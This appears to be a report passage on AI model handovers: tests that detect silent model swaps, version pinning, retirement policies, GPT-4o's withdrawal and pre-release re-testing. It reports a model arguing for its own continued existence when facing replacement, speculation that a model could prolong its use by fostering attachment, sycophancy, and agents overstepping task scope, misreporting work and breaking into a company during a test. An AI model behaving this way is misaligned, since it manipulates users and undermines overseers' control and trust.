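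MMD = mean k(p, p′) + mean k(q, q′) − 2 × mean k(p, q)

Here p and p′ are two different answers from the reference set, and q and q′ are two different answers from the service under test. If one model wrote both sets, answers should be about as similar across the sets as within them, and the MMD should be close to zero.

Suppose a tester asks for a three-word weather forecast four times in March and four times in September. In March the service answers "warm and dry" three times and "warm and wet" once. In September it answers "cold but dry" three times and "cold but wet" once. Two answers from the same month share 2.5 words on average. A March answer and a September answer can match only in the last word, and they share 0.625 words on average. The MMD is 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 0.625 = 3.75.

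To find out whether 3.75 is surprisingly large, the tester calculates the MMD for each of the 70 ways to split the eight answers into two groups of four. Only the original split and the same split with the groups swapped reach 3.75, and the next highest value is 0.83. The *p-value*, the share of splits that score at least as high as the original, is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03. A tester who had chosen the usual threshold of 0.05 would conclude that the service had changed. With hundreds of answers there are too many splits to list, so the software tries many random ones.

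Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered by storing the weights less precisely or by adding a statistical watermark to the text. It detected a median of 77.4% of these changes, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Detection rates varied widely. The test detected 8-bit compression every time in Meta's Llama-3 70B but only 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B, barely above the false alarm rate.

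Replacing one model with another is usually easier to detect. In a harder version of the test, which compared characters instead of tokens, Gao and colleagues detected every swap among 13 models except some within the Llama family. They distinguished Llama-3 8B from its successor, Llama-3.1 8B, only 76% of the time. This result is less reassuring for handovers, because an ordinary upgrade replaces a model with a closely related one. Larger samples would make detection more likely.

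In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies offered Llama models (an endpoint is one company's service for one model). Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them differed from Meta's version of the model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI and that the company did not see the results before publication.

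### Cheaper tests

One audit of this kind cost Gao and colleagues less than a dollar, but a single audit can't detect later changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) calculated that checking one endpoint every hour with Gao's method would cost $146 a year. They also mention DailyBench, which monitored five models with standard benchmarks and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

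Their own method sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of the leading candidates for that token. These numbers carry far more information than the token alone, and an update to the weights normally changes them. The test averages them over repeated requests and uses shuffling, as above, to decide whether the averages have shifted. It detected changes as small as one step of further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

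*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by looking for prompts where the model's top next tokens are tied or nearly tied. A model gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors higher-scoring tokens. The odds between two tokens are e^(gap/T), where gap is the difference between their scores and T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, two tied tokens come up equally often. If an update moves one score by 0.05, the odds become about 148 to 1, and the tester sees the same answer nearly every time. The same update would make no visible difference on a prompt whose top token was far ahead.

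To find tied prompts, the researchers sent short random inputs three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one tied prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. They then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. In January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

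*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test for relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models. The tester asks a model to pick at random from a short list of items such as numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some items more often than others, and which ones they favour differs from model to model. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each, then compares how often each item is picked with results from a trusted source, normally the developer's own API. The researchers tried the test on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For each of the four models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time.

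| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text answers and a reference set | $146 a year | Mild compression of some models; partial swaps |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | $0.14 a year | Changes that leave the first token alone |
| Tied prompts | The first word of each answer, at very low temperature | $2.20 a year | Services with no tied prompts or with hidden reasoning |
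| Random-choice questions | 250 short answers and a trusted source | $0.003 to $0.048 a check | Relays that recognise the questions |

The yearly costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. They are only a rough guide, because the tests catch different shares of changes for the same money.

A provider can hide a change of model in several ways. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that Gao's test did no better than chance when a provider sent only a fifth of requests to a compressed version of the model. A company that first introduces a new model to a small share of its users could escape detection in the same way, even if it isn't trying to hide anything. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, since Cai and colleagues could often make other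 developers' models misidentify themselves with a one-line system prompt saying they were Llama.

### What a positive result means

A positive result shows that a service's answers have changed, but not what caused the change. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone noticed, at one point affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A good test might have detected the change early, but the tester could easily have concluded that the model had been replaced.

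*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often harmless changes are mistaken for a change of model. Its test raised an alarm in 78% of cases when a different model was answering, in 61% when the same model was set to reason for more or less time, and in 8% when the same model was running at a slightly different temperature. The test also estimated how much traffic had gone to another model. This estimate was much lower for changes in reasoning time (0.14) than for real substitutions (0.53), which helps to separate the two, though not perfectly.

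Asking the provider may not reveal which model is being served. In their log probability study, Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI. They asked some of the companies about the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. A regulator with the power to demand an answer would probably learn more.

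A statistically clear change may not matter to users. One further training step can trigger the most sensitive tests while leaving an assistant's advice about money or medicine practically the same. A positive result is best treated as a reason to re-examine the model on the tasks people use it for. For assistants that act on someone's behalf, this should cover their actions as well as their writing. *AgentProv* (2026) calculates the MMD from the tools a model chooses, which is closer to what matters when a new model inherits access to a calendar or a payment card.

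Outsiders have the most trouble testing consumer apps, which the people with the longest-standing habits of trust use. The published audits used APIs, where the tester can set the temperature and send hundreds of identical requests. A chatbot app usually offers no such control, and its stored memory can make two users' answers differ even when the model is the same.

### Tying a name to a file

An outsider could rely on an identifier that the provider cannot quietly reuse, rather than inferring the model from its answers. A *content hash* is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different code, so a hash can't be pointed at a new model as the name "assistant-latest" can. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies every version by such a hash and keeps earlier versions available. According to Abraham and Bucknall, an evaluator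 who writes down the hash can later check that the service is running an identical copy.

Abraham and Bucknall studied nine developers and found none whose API responses an outsider could trace to the exact version described in a safety evaluation. Even when the model's name matches the one in the evaluation, outsiders cannot confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers are the ones the evaluators tested. Customers of Microsoft's Azure service and of OpenAI's own API can get different behaviour from the same weights, because Azure by default applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's API does not.

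A hash still leaves some doubt, because the host reports it and could in principle run something else. Attested hardware addresses this by using processors that can vouch for what they run. Some recent processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and produce a signed statement of what they have loaded there. A customer who compares this statement with a published hash has to trust the chip's manufacturer but no longer has to take the provider's word.

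Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B on an Nvidia H100 chip to measure how much this protection slows a model down. With 64 requests at once, the chip produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, a loss of just under 3%. With a single request, the loss was about 15%. A test of one small model on one chip is limited evidence about the largest commercial systems, which run across many chips. Other systems prove mathematically that a given model produced a given answer, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one of them needs several minutes per proof for a mid-sized model, which is too slow for conversation.

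The main obstacle is probably what providers would have to do, rather than the chip's speed. They would have to offer attestation, publish hashes of their models and make the surrounding software open to inspection. Secrecy is a weak objection to publishing a hash, since that doesn't reveal the model's weights, but a stronger objection to opening up the rest of the software. The hash would be useful as evidence of safety only if the model's evaluators had recorded the same one.

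### Terms that restrict testing

Testing a service may also breach its terms. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader clauses against building competing products. Cohere, which ranked second for disclosure in the same study, explicitly bars access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI use the broader clauses, and it is debatable whether these cover independent audits.

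In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this type, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. Developers have a fair reason for such clauses, since a rival can use a model's answers to train its own. But a researcher without a legal department may avoid tests that such a clause might prohibit.

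Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal *safe harbour*, a rule that would protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. A strict ban on commercial purposes might exclude integrators, who have the most practical reason to check what they are buying. A provider notified before a test could prepare for it, so the notice period should start after the tester has collected the answers.

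### Adoption and cost

University researchers ran the audits of commercial services described above. Gao's team and both of Chauvin's teams have released their code, so an integrator with a programmer could use it now. The tests and Replicate's hashes remain voluntary. Attested hardware is on the market, but providers decide whether to use it for this purpose. The safe harbour is only a proposal.

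The tester pays a little for the requests and probably much more for someone's time to investigate the results. The log probability study recorded 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, using a deliberately high threshold. At that rate, an integrator that depends on one model would have to investigate about once a year, and could avoid making constant monitoring anyone's job. The tests don't delay new models or take features away from users. Attestation would put more of the burden on providers, who would have to accept slower chips and document exactly what they run.

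## Staying on an older model version

An integrator that learns of a new model, from a changelog or from its own tests, may want to keep the old one for a while. *Version pinning* means staying on a chosen snapshot of a model until one decides to move. It delays the whole handover, because nothing passes to a new model until that model is in service. Cloud companies offer pinning, mostly to developers, because their business customers' software tends to break when a model changes. ChatGPT users have had a similar option for limited periods, on terms that OpenAI set.

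### How developers pin a model

An integrator pins a model by putting a snapshot's full identifier, rather than an alias, in its software's settings. Barking Iguana's *Surviving a Model Deprecation on Bedrock*, a developer's guide written partly with a language model's help, gives the usual motive. A company might use a model to turn customers' emails into database records, which another program then reads. A newer model may format the records slightly differently without producing an error message, and the company finds out when the second program fails or a customer complains.

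Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which sells OpenAI's models to businesses, lets a customer choose what happens to each *deployment*, the customer's named connection to a model. Microsoft's *Working with models* lists three settings.

| Azure setting | When a new default version appears | When the current version retires |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade to each new default | Azure upgrades the deployment within two weeks | The deployment has normally moved already |
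| Upgrade when the current version expires | The deployment stays as it is | Azure upgrades it to the current default |
| Never upgrade automatically | The deployment stays as it is | The deployment stops working |

If the customer has never set the option, Azure automatically upgrades the deployment when its model version is retired. An integrator may therefore pick a specific version, believe the choice is permanent, and later find its product running on a model that nobody there chose. Only the last setting requires someone at the integrator to make a decision, and the integrator loses its service if nobody does.

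Microsoft says it notifies customers at least two weeks before a new version becomes the default. Customers can test the new version in a separate deployment as soon as it comes out, and they can switch back to the previous major version until that version retires. However, automatic upgrades may start before the retirement date. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a summary of Microsoft's schedule by the tracking service Change Radar, standard GPT-4o deployments retired on 31 March 2026, with upgrades beginning on 9 March.

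These settings cover only Azure's standard deployments. Customers that rent a fixed amount of computing capacity decide when to move to a new model, and they can replace the model without changing the deployment's name. Azure then shifts the traffic over 20 to 30 minutes. In Microsoft's own example, a deployment with "gpt-4o" in its name ends up running GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. Pinning lets an integrator control the move to a new model, but the integrator can make that move without its users seeing any sign of it, just as a provider can.

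### Amazon's rules before and after September 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, never moves customers to a new model on Bedrock, its service for selling models from many developers. After a model's end-of-life date, requests to it fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer. Customers have to choose a successor and change their own settings.

How long customers can stay on an older model depends on when it launched on Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models launched there before 7 September 2026. These stay available for at least twelve months, and customers get at least six months' notice before a model is withdrawn. The model has "Legacy" status during the notice period. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, became a Legacy model on 8 October 2026. Its developer, Anthropic, may charge more for it from 8 January 2027, and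 requests will fail after 8 April 2027.

For models launched since 7 September, AWS's *Model lifecycle* refers customers to each model's information card, which gives a notice period of either six months or 45 days. Most models get six months, but an integrator would do well to check for the shorter period before building a product on a model. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, the card for OpenAI's flagship, sets a minimum of six months' notice and an end of life no earlier than 8 September 2027. GPT-6.1 Sol has no minimum period of its own on Bedrock and follows OpenAI's terms, including their exceptions for safety and compliance.

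Customers in some regions may get less warning than the general rule suggests. AWS lists Claude 3 Haiku in its Mumbai, Singapore and Seoul regions as entering Legacy status on 10 October 2026 and reaching end of life on 13 November, which gives customers who follow only their own region 34 days' notice. Customers who also followed other regions could have anticipated this earlier, because Amazon gave the model Legacy status there in March.

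Legacy status also restricts access to a pinned model before its end date. New customers can't start using the model, and existing ones may lose access if they don't call it for 15 days. An integrator that moves to a new model but wants the old one as a fallback therefore has to keep using the old one. Barking Iguana suggests sending it either scheduled test requests or a small share of real requests.

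Developers that sell their own models directly set different periods. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, such as those tuned for chat, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". For OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's *Model retirements* promises 60 days' notice and a retirement date at least 365 days after launch.

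| Service | Minimum notice | On the retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, models launched before 7 September 2026 | 6 months | Requests fail |
| Bedrock, models launched since then | 6 months or 45 days | Requests fail |
| Azure, OpenAI models | 60 days | Azure upgrades the deployment unless the customer has opted out |
| Anthropic's API | 60 days | Requests fail |
| OpenAI's API | 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | Customers have to switch models |

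### One model, several retirement dates

Each service sets its own retirement dates, so a model can remain available on one service after its developer has retired it. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku through its API on 20 April 2026, while most Bedrock regions kept it until 10 September, 143 days later. They found a longer gap for a version of Cohere's Command R, which Cohere retired in September 2025 and Bedrock served until August 2026.

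Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its API on 28 October 2025, after 76 days' notice. AWS gives the model's end date in Mumbai, Singapore and Seoul as 13 November 2026, more than a year later. Two tutoring apps built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore change models a year apart only because their makers bought it from different companies.

An integrator's choice of host partly determines how long it can keep using a model. A regulator therefore can't tell from a developer's retirement notice when a model stopped advising people.

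### What staying costs an integrator

On Bedrock, an older model can become more expensive before it is switched off. For models launched before September 2026, the Legacy period ends with "public extended access", which begins after at least three months in Legacy and lasts at least three more. The model's developer sets the price during extended access.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 normally costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*, AWS's listing for the model in Amazon's online marketplace. Under extended access, these prices double to $6 and $30 from 1 December 2025, according to the price list in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*. The table shows the monthly bill for an integrator that sends the model 1 billion tokens and receives 200 million.

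| | Input: 1,000 million tokens | Output: 200 million tokens | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary price | 1,000 × $3 = $3,000 | 200 × $15 = $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Extended access | 1,000 × $6 = $6,000 | 200 × $30 = $6,000 | $12,000 |

That volume would cover a million exchanges of 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens each, so the price per exchange rises from 0.6 cents to 1.2 cents. Three months of extended access would cost an extra $18,000. AWS lists the standard price of the newer Claude Sonnet 5 as $3 and $15 from September 2026, so moving to it would bring the bill back to $6,000 if the new model used the same number of tokens.

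A company whose work can wait could avoid the surcharge by submitting requests in bulk, which Bedrock processes at half price. That brings extended access back down to $3 and $15. An assistant that has to answer people immediately can't use this discount. Barking Iguana notes that Amazon's rules for models launched since September 2026 mention no extended-access period. The surcharge may therefore disappear as the older models are retired.

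Doubling the price may cover the expense of running a model for fewer customers, or it may be meant to push those customers off it. The price alone doesn't show which. Either way, an integrator that stays pays more, and one with thin margins will probably move as soon as the surcharge starts.

Pinning lets the integrator choose when to move to a new model, but the integrator still has to do the work of moving. Barking Iguana gives an invented but plausible example of a company that uses a model to sort customer-support tickets. The team tests the successor on a few hundred saved tickets with known correct labels. The new model agrees with the old one on 97% of them but treats some billing questions differently, so the team clarifies the instructions and adds two examples. It then sends the new model 5% of live requests, then 25%, then all of them. A company that has trained its own variant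 of the old model has more work to do, because it may have to repeat that training on the successor.

### Why developers retire old models

Developers have their own reasons to limit pinning. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) argues that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with the number of models. This is probably partly because each model has to be loaded onto expensive chips, which can't serve a popular model while they hold one that few people use.

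The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the cost is real and that keeping every model fully available would be impractical. Some commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post were less convinced. One expected most of the cost to come from answering millions of users, so a model run only occasionally would need very little computing power. Another asked how OpenAI managed to keep roughly a hundred models in its API if this was impractical.

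Anthropic gives no dollar figures with its claim, so outsiders can't settle the argument. Both sides could be partly right. Someone who asks the old model a question isn't asking the new one, so much of the cost of answering moves from one model to the other. Keeping the old model loaded is an additional cost, and it is highest per user for the models with the fewest users.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring a retired model back, but until it does, users can't keep talking to that model. Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, without committing to act on them. After a pilot interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6, it published guidance for users moving between models.

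Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and made no similar promise for other models.

Anthropic's reasons for these commitments are users who value particular models, research on older models, the possible welfare of the models themselves, and a safety problem. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and it sometimes behaved badly when the researchers left it no acceptable way to object. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements will make such behaviour less likely. It does not list inherited influence as a reason for the commitments.

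### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

Consumers can rarely pin a model version. The best-known exception is GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced with GPT-5 for most ChatGPT users on 6–7 August 2025. After protests, OpenAI restored it within days as a "legacy" option that paying users could select instead of the default. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work and had preferred the old model's warmth.

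The option to stay on GPT-4o in ChatGPT lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave individual users, the people most personally attached to it, 15 days' notice. Business customers kept GPT-4o inside their Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that developers who used a chat version of GPT-4o through the API had about three months to stop using it.

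OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is a fair basis for deciding where to spend computing power, but a poor measure of how many people would miss the model. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% of them could be several hundred thousand people. If the total included free users, who could not select GPT-4o, the share among subscribers must have been higher. Defaults also affect the figure, because people who don't open the menu use whichever model the company has preselected.

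OpenAI has since given longer notice for some models. In May 2026 it announced a 90-day sunset period for o3 and a 30-day one for GPT-4.5, according to its *Model release notes*. Both models were available only to paying users who selected them in their settings.

### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, by Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, is the most detailed account of the August protest. Lai collected English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all of them and marked which of ten themes each contained.

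Attachment to GPT-4o appeared in 27% of posts, about twice as many as the roughly 13% that described depending on it for work. One person who used it for work called it a partner in a creative business and its sudden loss a huge blow. Both attachment and work dependence appeared in 6% of posts. Well over half of the posts fitted none of the ten themes.

Lai then asked when complaints turned into demands for rights. A computer program searched each post for words about losing a choice and for words about users' rights, consent or a say in how the platform is run. Such demands appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a lost choice and in 14.9% of the others, making them 1.85 times as common (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). Expressions of grief and betrayal were not clearly linked to mentions of a lost choice.

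The connection was strongest in posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed". About 52% of those posts also demanded rights, compared with about 15% of posts that described the loss of choice more mildly. But only 31 posts used the strongest language, and Lai calls the difference suggestive.

Some of the link may come from the way people write. Someone who complains of having a choice taken away is already close to talking about rights, even though the program used separate word lists for the two. The 1,482 posts also came from just 381 accounts, but the calculation treats every post as a separate observation, so the published interval probably understates the uncertainty. Lai acknowledges that people perform for an audience on social media. The hashtag also selected for people who wanted GPT-4o back.

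Lai didn't set out to study inherited influence, but the posts are still relevant to it. Many of these users did not transfer their trust to the new model, so GPT-4o's influence over them did not pass to GPT-5. One wrote that a companion called Rui was no longer Rui without GPT-4o, although the app and the account were the same. Users who barely noticed which model they had would not have posted, and they are the ones most likely to have given GPT-5 the trust they had in GPT-4o.

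Lai's evidence also suggests that companies should ask users before replacing a model, or at least let them decline for a time. Earlier research that Lai cites found that people adapt better to opt-in changes with clear settings, because they keep a sense of control. Lai recommends that companies retiring a model give users options such as an archive, access to the old version, or a way to carry parts of the relationship to another model.

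### The case against keeping the old model

Pinning protects people from an unfamiliar model by leaving them with the familiar one and its faults. GPT-4o was a questionable model to preserve. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to it because the model flattered people too much. Some of the users who most wanted to keep GPT-4o described its very strong influence on them. In one post in Lai's collection, a user credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression and called it "my everything". It may have helped that person a great deal. But users' wish to keep a model isn't good evidence that it is harmless, especially when it is unusually good at getting people to like it.

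Popularity can also keep a model in service. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of withdrawing it because the model had devoted users. A colder model with the same faults would probably have been retired without much protest. Anthropic's tests show that a model can produce arguments against its own replacement when the scenario prompts it to. Together, these facts suggest that a model could prolong its own use by encouraging attachment, whether or not anyone intended it to. Neither Lai nor Anthropic tested that possibility, and GPT-4o's return doesn't show that it happened.

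Delayed repairs are a more routine problem. A provider can't retrain a pinned snapshot, because the result would be a different snapshot. It can still add a new classifier or change the system prompt, which fixes some faults, so even a pinned assistant's behaviour may change. Faults that only retraining would fix remain until the customer switches to a newer version. Anthropic warns that models awaiting retirement are likely to be less reliable than current ones.

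Existing policies sensibly limit the damage from faults in older models. Amazon and Anthropic close a model to new customers once they announce its retirement, so an unrepaired fault reaches fewer people over time. OpenAI's exception for safety and compliance lets it withdraw a dangerous model without waiting out the six-month notice period. But OpenAI alone decides when the exception applies, and it could in principle call an inconvenient model unsafe. That would be harder if a company had to publish the fault that led it to shorten the notice period.

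The objection is strongest for assistants that people confide in and weakest for narrow tasks. A company that sorts support tickets can measure the old model's errors and decide to accept them for six months. Someone emotionally attached to a chatbot has no comparable test, and the attachment may be part of the problem. In either case, pinning does little to reduce an assistant's influence. It can only ensure that someone makes a decision before that influence passes to a different model.

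### Whether a fixed end date makes pinning only a delay

Most promises to keep models available appear in the providers' own documentation, which they can rewrite, as Amazon did in September 2026 when it introduced the 45-day notice period for some new models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report a new frontier model, not to keep the old one running. A contract can give firmer protection, since Bedrock's rules allow private arrangements that continue a customer's access after the end date. A large bank might negotiate such an arrangement, but a ChatGPT subscriber would be unlikely to get one.

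If the developer has published a model's weights, an integrator can avoid the end date by running its own copy of the model. Bedrock also lets customers import their own weights, and according to Barking Iguana, no Amazon retirement schedule applies to the underlying model in that case. The integrator is then responsible for finding and fixing the model's faults. This option isn't available for GPT-4o or the Claude models, because their developers haven't published the weights.

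For everyone else, pinning only delays the move to a new model, and how the delay ends matters as much as how long it lasts. When Bedrock switches off a model, the integrator has to choose a successor, which may come from a different developer. When an Azure deployment with no upgrade option set reaches the same point, the new model takes over unless somebody objects. Even if both services gave the same notice, only the Azure handover would be automatic.

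Consumer apps could borrow Bedrock's rule. When a provider retires a model, the app could pause the features that depend on stored memory or account permissions until the user picks a successor, while ordinary questions go to the new default. This would take little computing power, because the provider wouldn't have to keep the old model running. It would annoy people who don't care which model they use, so it makes sense only for retirements, not for every small update.

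Delaying the switch may even increase the influence that passes to the new model if nobody tests or decides anything in the meantime. Over another six months with the old model, a user tells the assistant more about themselves, connects another account and gets further out of the habit of checking its answers. The new model then inherits all of that as well.

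## Re-testing by the developer before a new model is released

Staying on an old model for a few months longer helps mainly if somebody tests the new one in the meantime. A *re-evaluation gate* is a rule that a new or changed model must pass stated tests before it replaces the old one in a given use. The developer can apply the earliest gate because it has the model before customers do.

Re-testing before release can stop every part of a handover at once, because a model that fails doesn't take over anyone's memory, permissions or habits. It also protects people who use a chatbot app and can't pin a version. But the developer writes the tests, marks them and decides what to do about the results, so the handover is still automatic when a model passes. Developers built these checks to catch dangerous abilities, misuse and bad answers, not to limit inherited influence.

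### How OpenAI's gate works

OpenAI described its review process for any planned update to a ChatGPT model in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published after a bad update to GPT-4o. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each combining many small changes to its training.

OpenAI first ran automated tests of a candidate model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff also talked to it at length, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests covered dangerous requests and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. For models that might have new dangerous abilities, OpenAI added tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and people inside and outside the company tried to make the model misbehave. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to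 a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one.

Of these checks, the safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to stop a release. The A/B test came late for a check on release, because its participants had already received the new model. They presumably brought their stored memory and their trust in ChatGPT with them, so the old model's influence passed to the new one for a small group before OpenAI had decided on the full release.

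OpenAI has a more formal procedure for dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, which sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for each kind of risk the company tracks. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The April 2025 version still applied in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). A model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development, and the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

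A developer can therefore still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and released it two days later with stronger protections.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or of their interests. The April update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

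OpenAI believes that several changes contributed to the sycophancy, although each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Training makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well, and people sometimes score answers higher for agreeing with them. Together, the new signals weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

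| Check before launch | What it showed | What OpenAI did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good results, but no launch test measured sycophancy | Counted it in the update's favour |
| A/B test | The users who tried the model seemed to like it | Launched because of it |
| Expert testers | Some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off | Overrode them |

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began putting the previous version back, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected people to find the change subtle.

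The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers. That is fair, but the testers had given OpenAI little to act on. They had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. A company that cancelled a launch whenever a few testers felt uneasy would release very little. A specific test for sycophancy would have given OpenAI a result that was harder to dismiss than the testers' unease.

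The A/B test is the more troubling part for inherited influence because it measured whether people liked the new model, and a flattering model does well on that measure. Users who already trusted ChatGPT had little reason to suspect the praise. A release test that relies on user ratings may therefore favour the models that are best at exploiting the trust they inherit. Memory may make this worse. OpenAI had seen memory add to sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

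OpenAI promised to treat deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, sometimes offer new models to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models, so at least some incremental changes now get their own safety report.

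### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that internal tests had found problems with safety, alignment (whether a model does what its developers and users intend) and keeping to the limits of a task. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

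A new model that inherits permissions and oversteps its instructions can do so with the customer's mailbox and bank card from its first day. If it also describes its work inaccurately, the customer may not find out. Withholding the model prevented this for every customer, including those who would never have read a notice about it.

The decision also fits the May 2025 promise, since OpenAI stopped a launch over how a model behaved and not only over what it could do. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI was following a fixed rule. The company's public explanation named a standard the model had missed but gave no score or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the result required OpenAI to stop the launch or management chose to. The company was also under unusual pressure because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. Without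 that pressure, OpenAI might judge a similar result differently.

OpenAI withheld only the flagship, and in October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI claimed that Terra was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, to stay within scope and to disclose honestly what had stopped it from finishing a task. A larger replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. Bloomberg reported that by then OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, and that it resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

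### Whether the tests cover influence

Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated a model's ability to change people's beliefs, along with its abilities in cybersecurity, weapons and autonomous action. OpenAI could not deploy a model that still rated above "medium" once safeguards were in place. The April 2025 version dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

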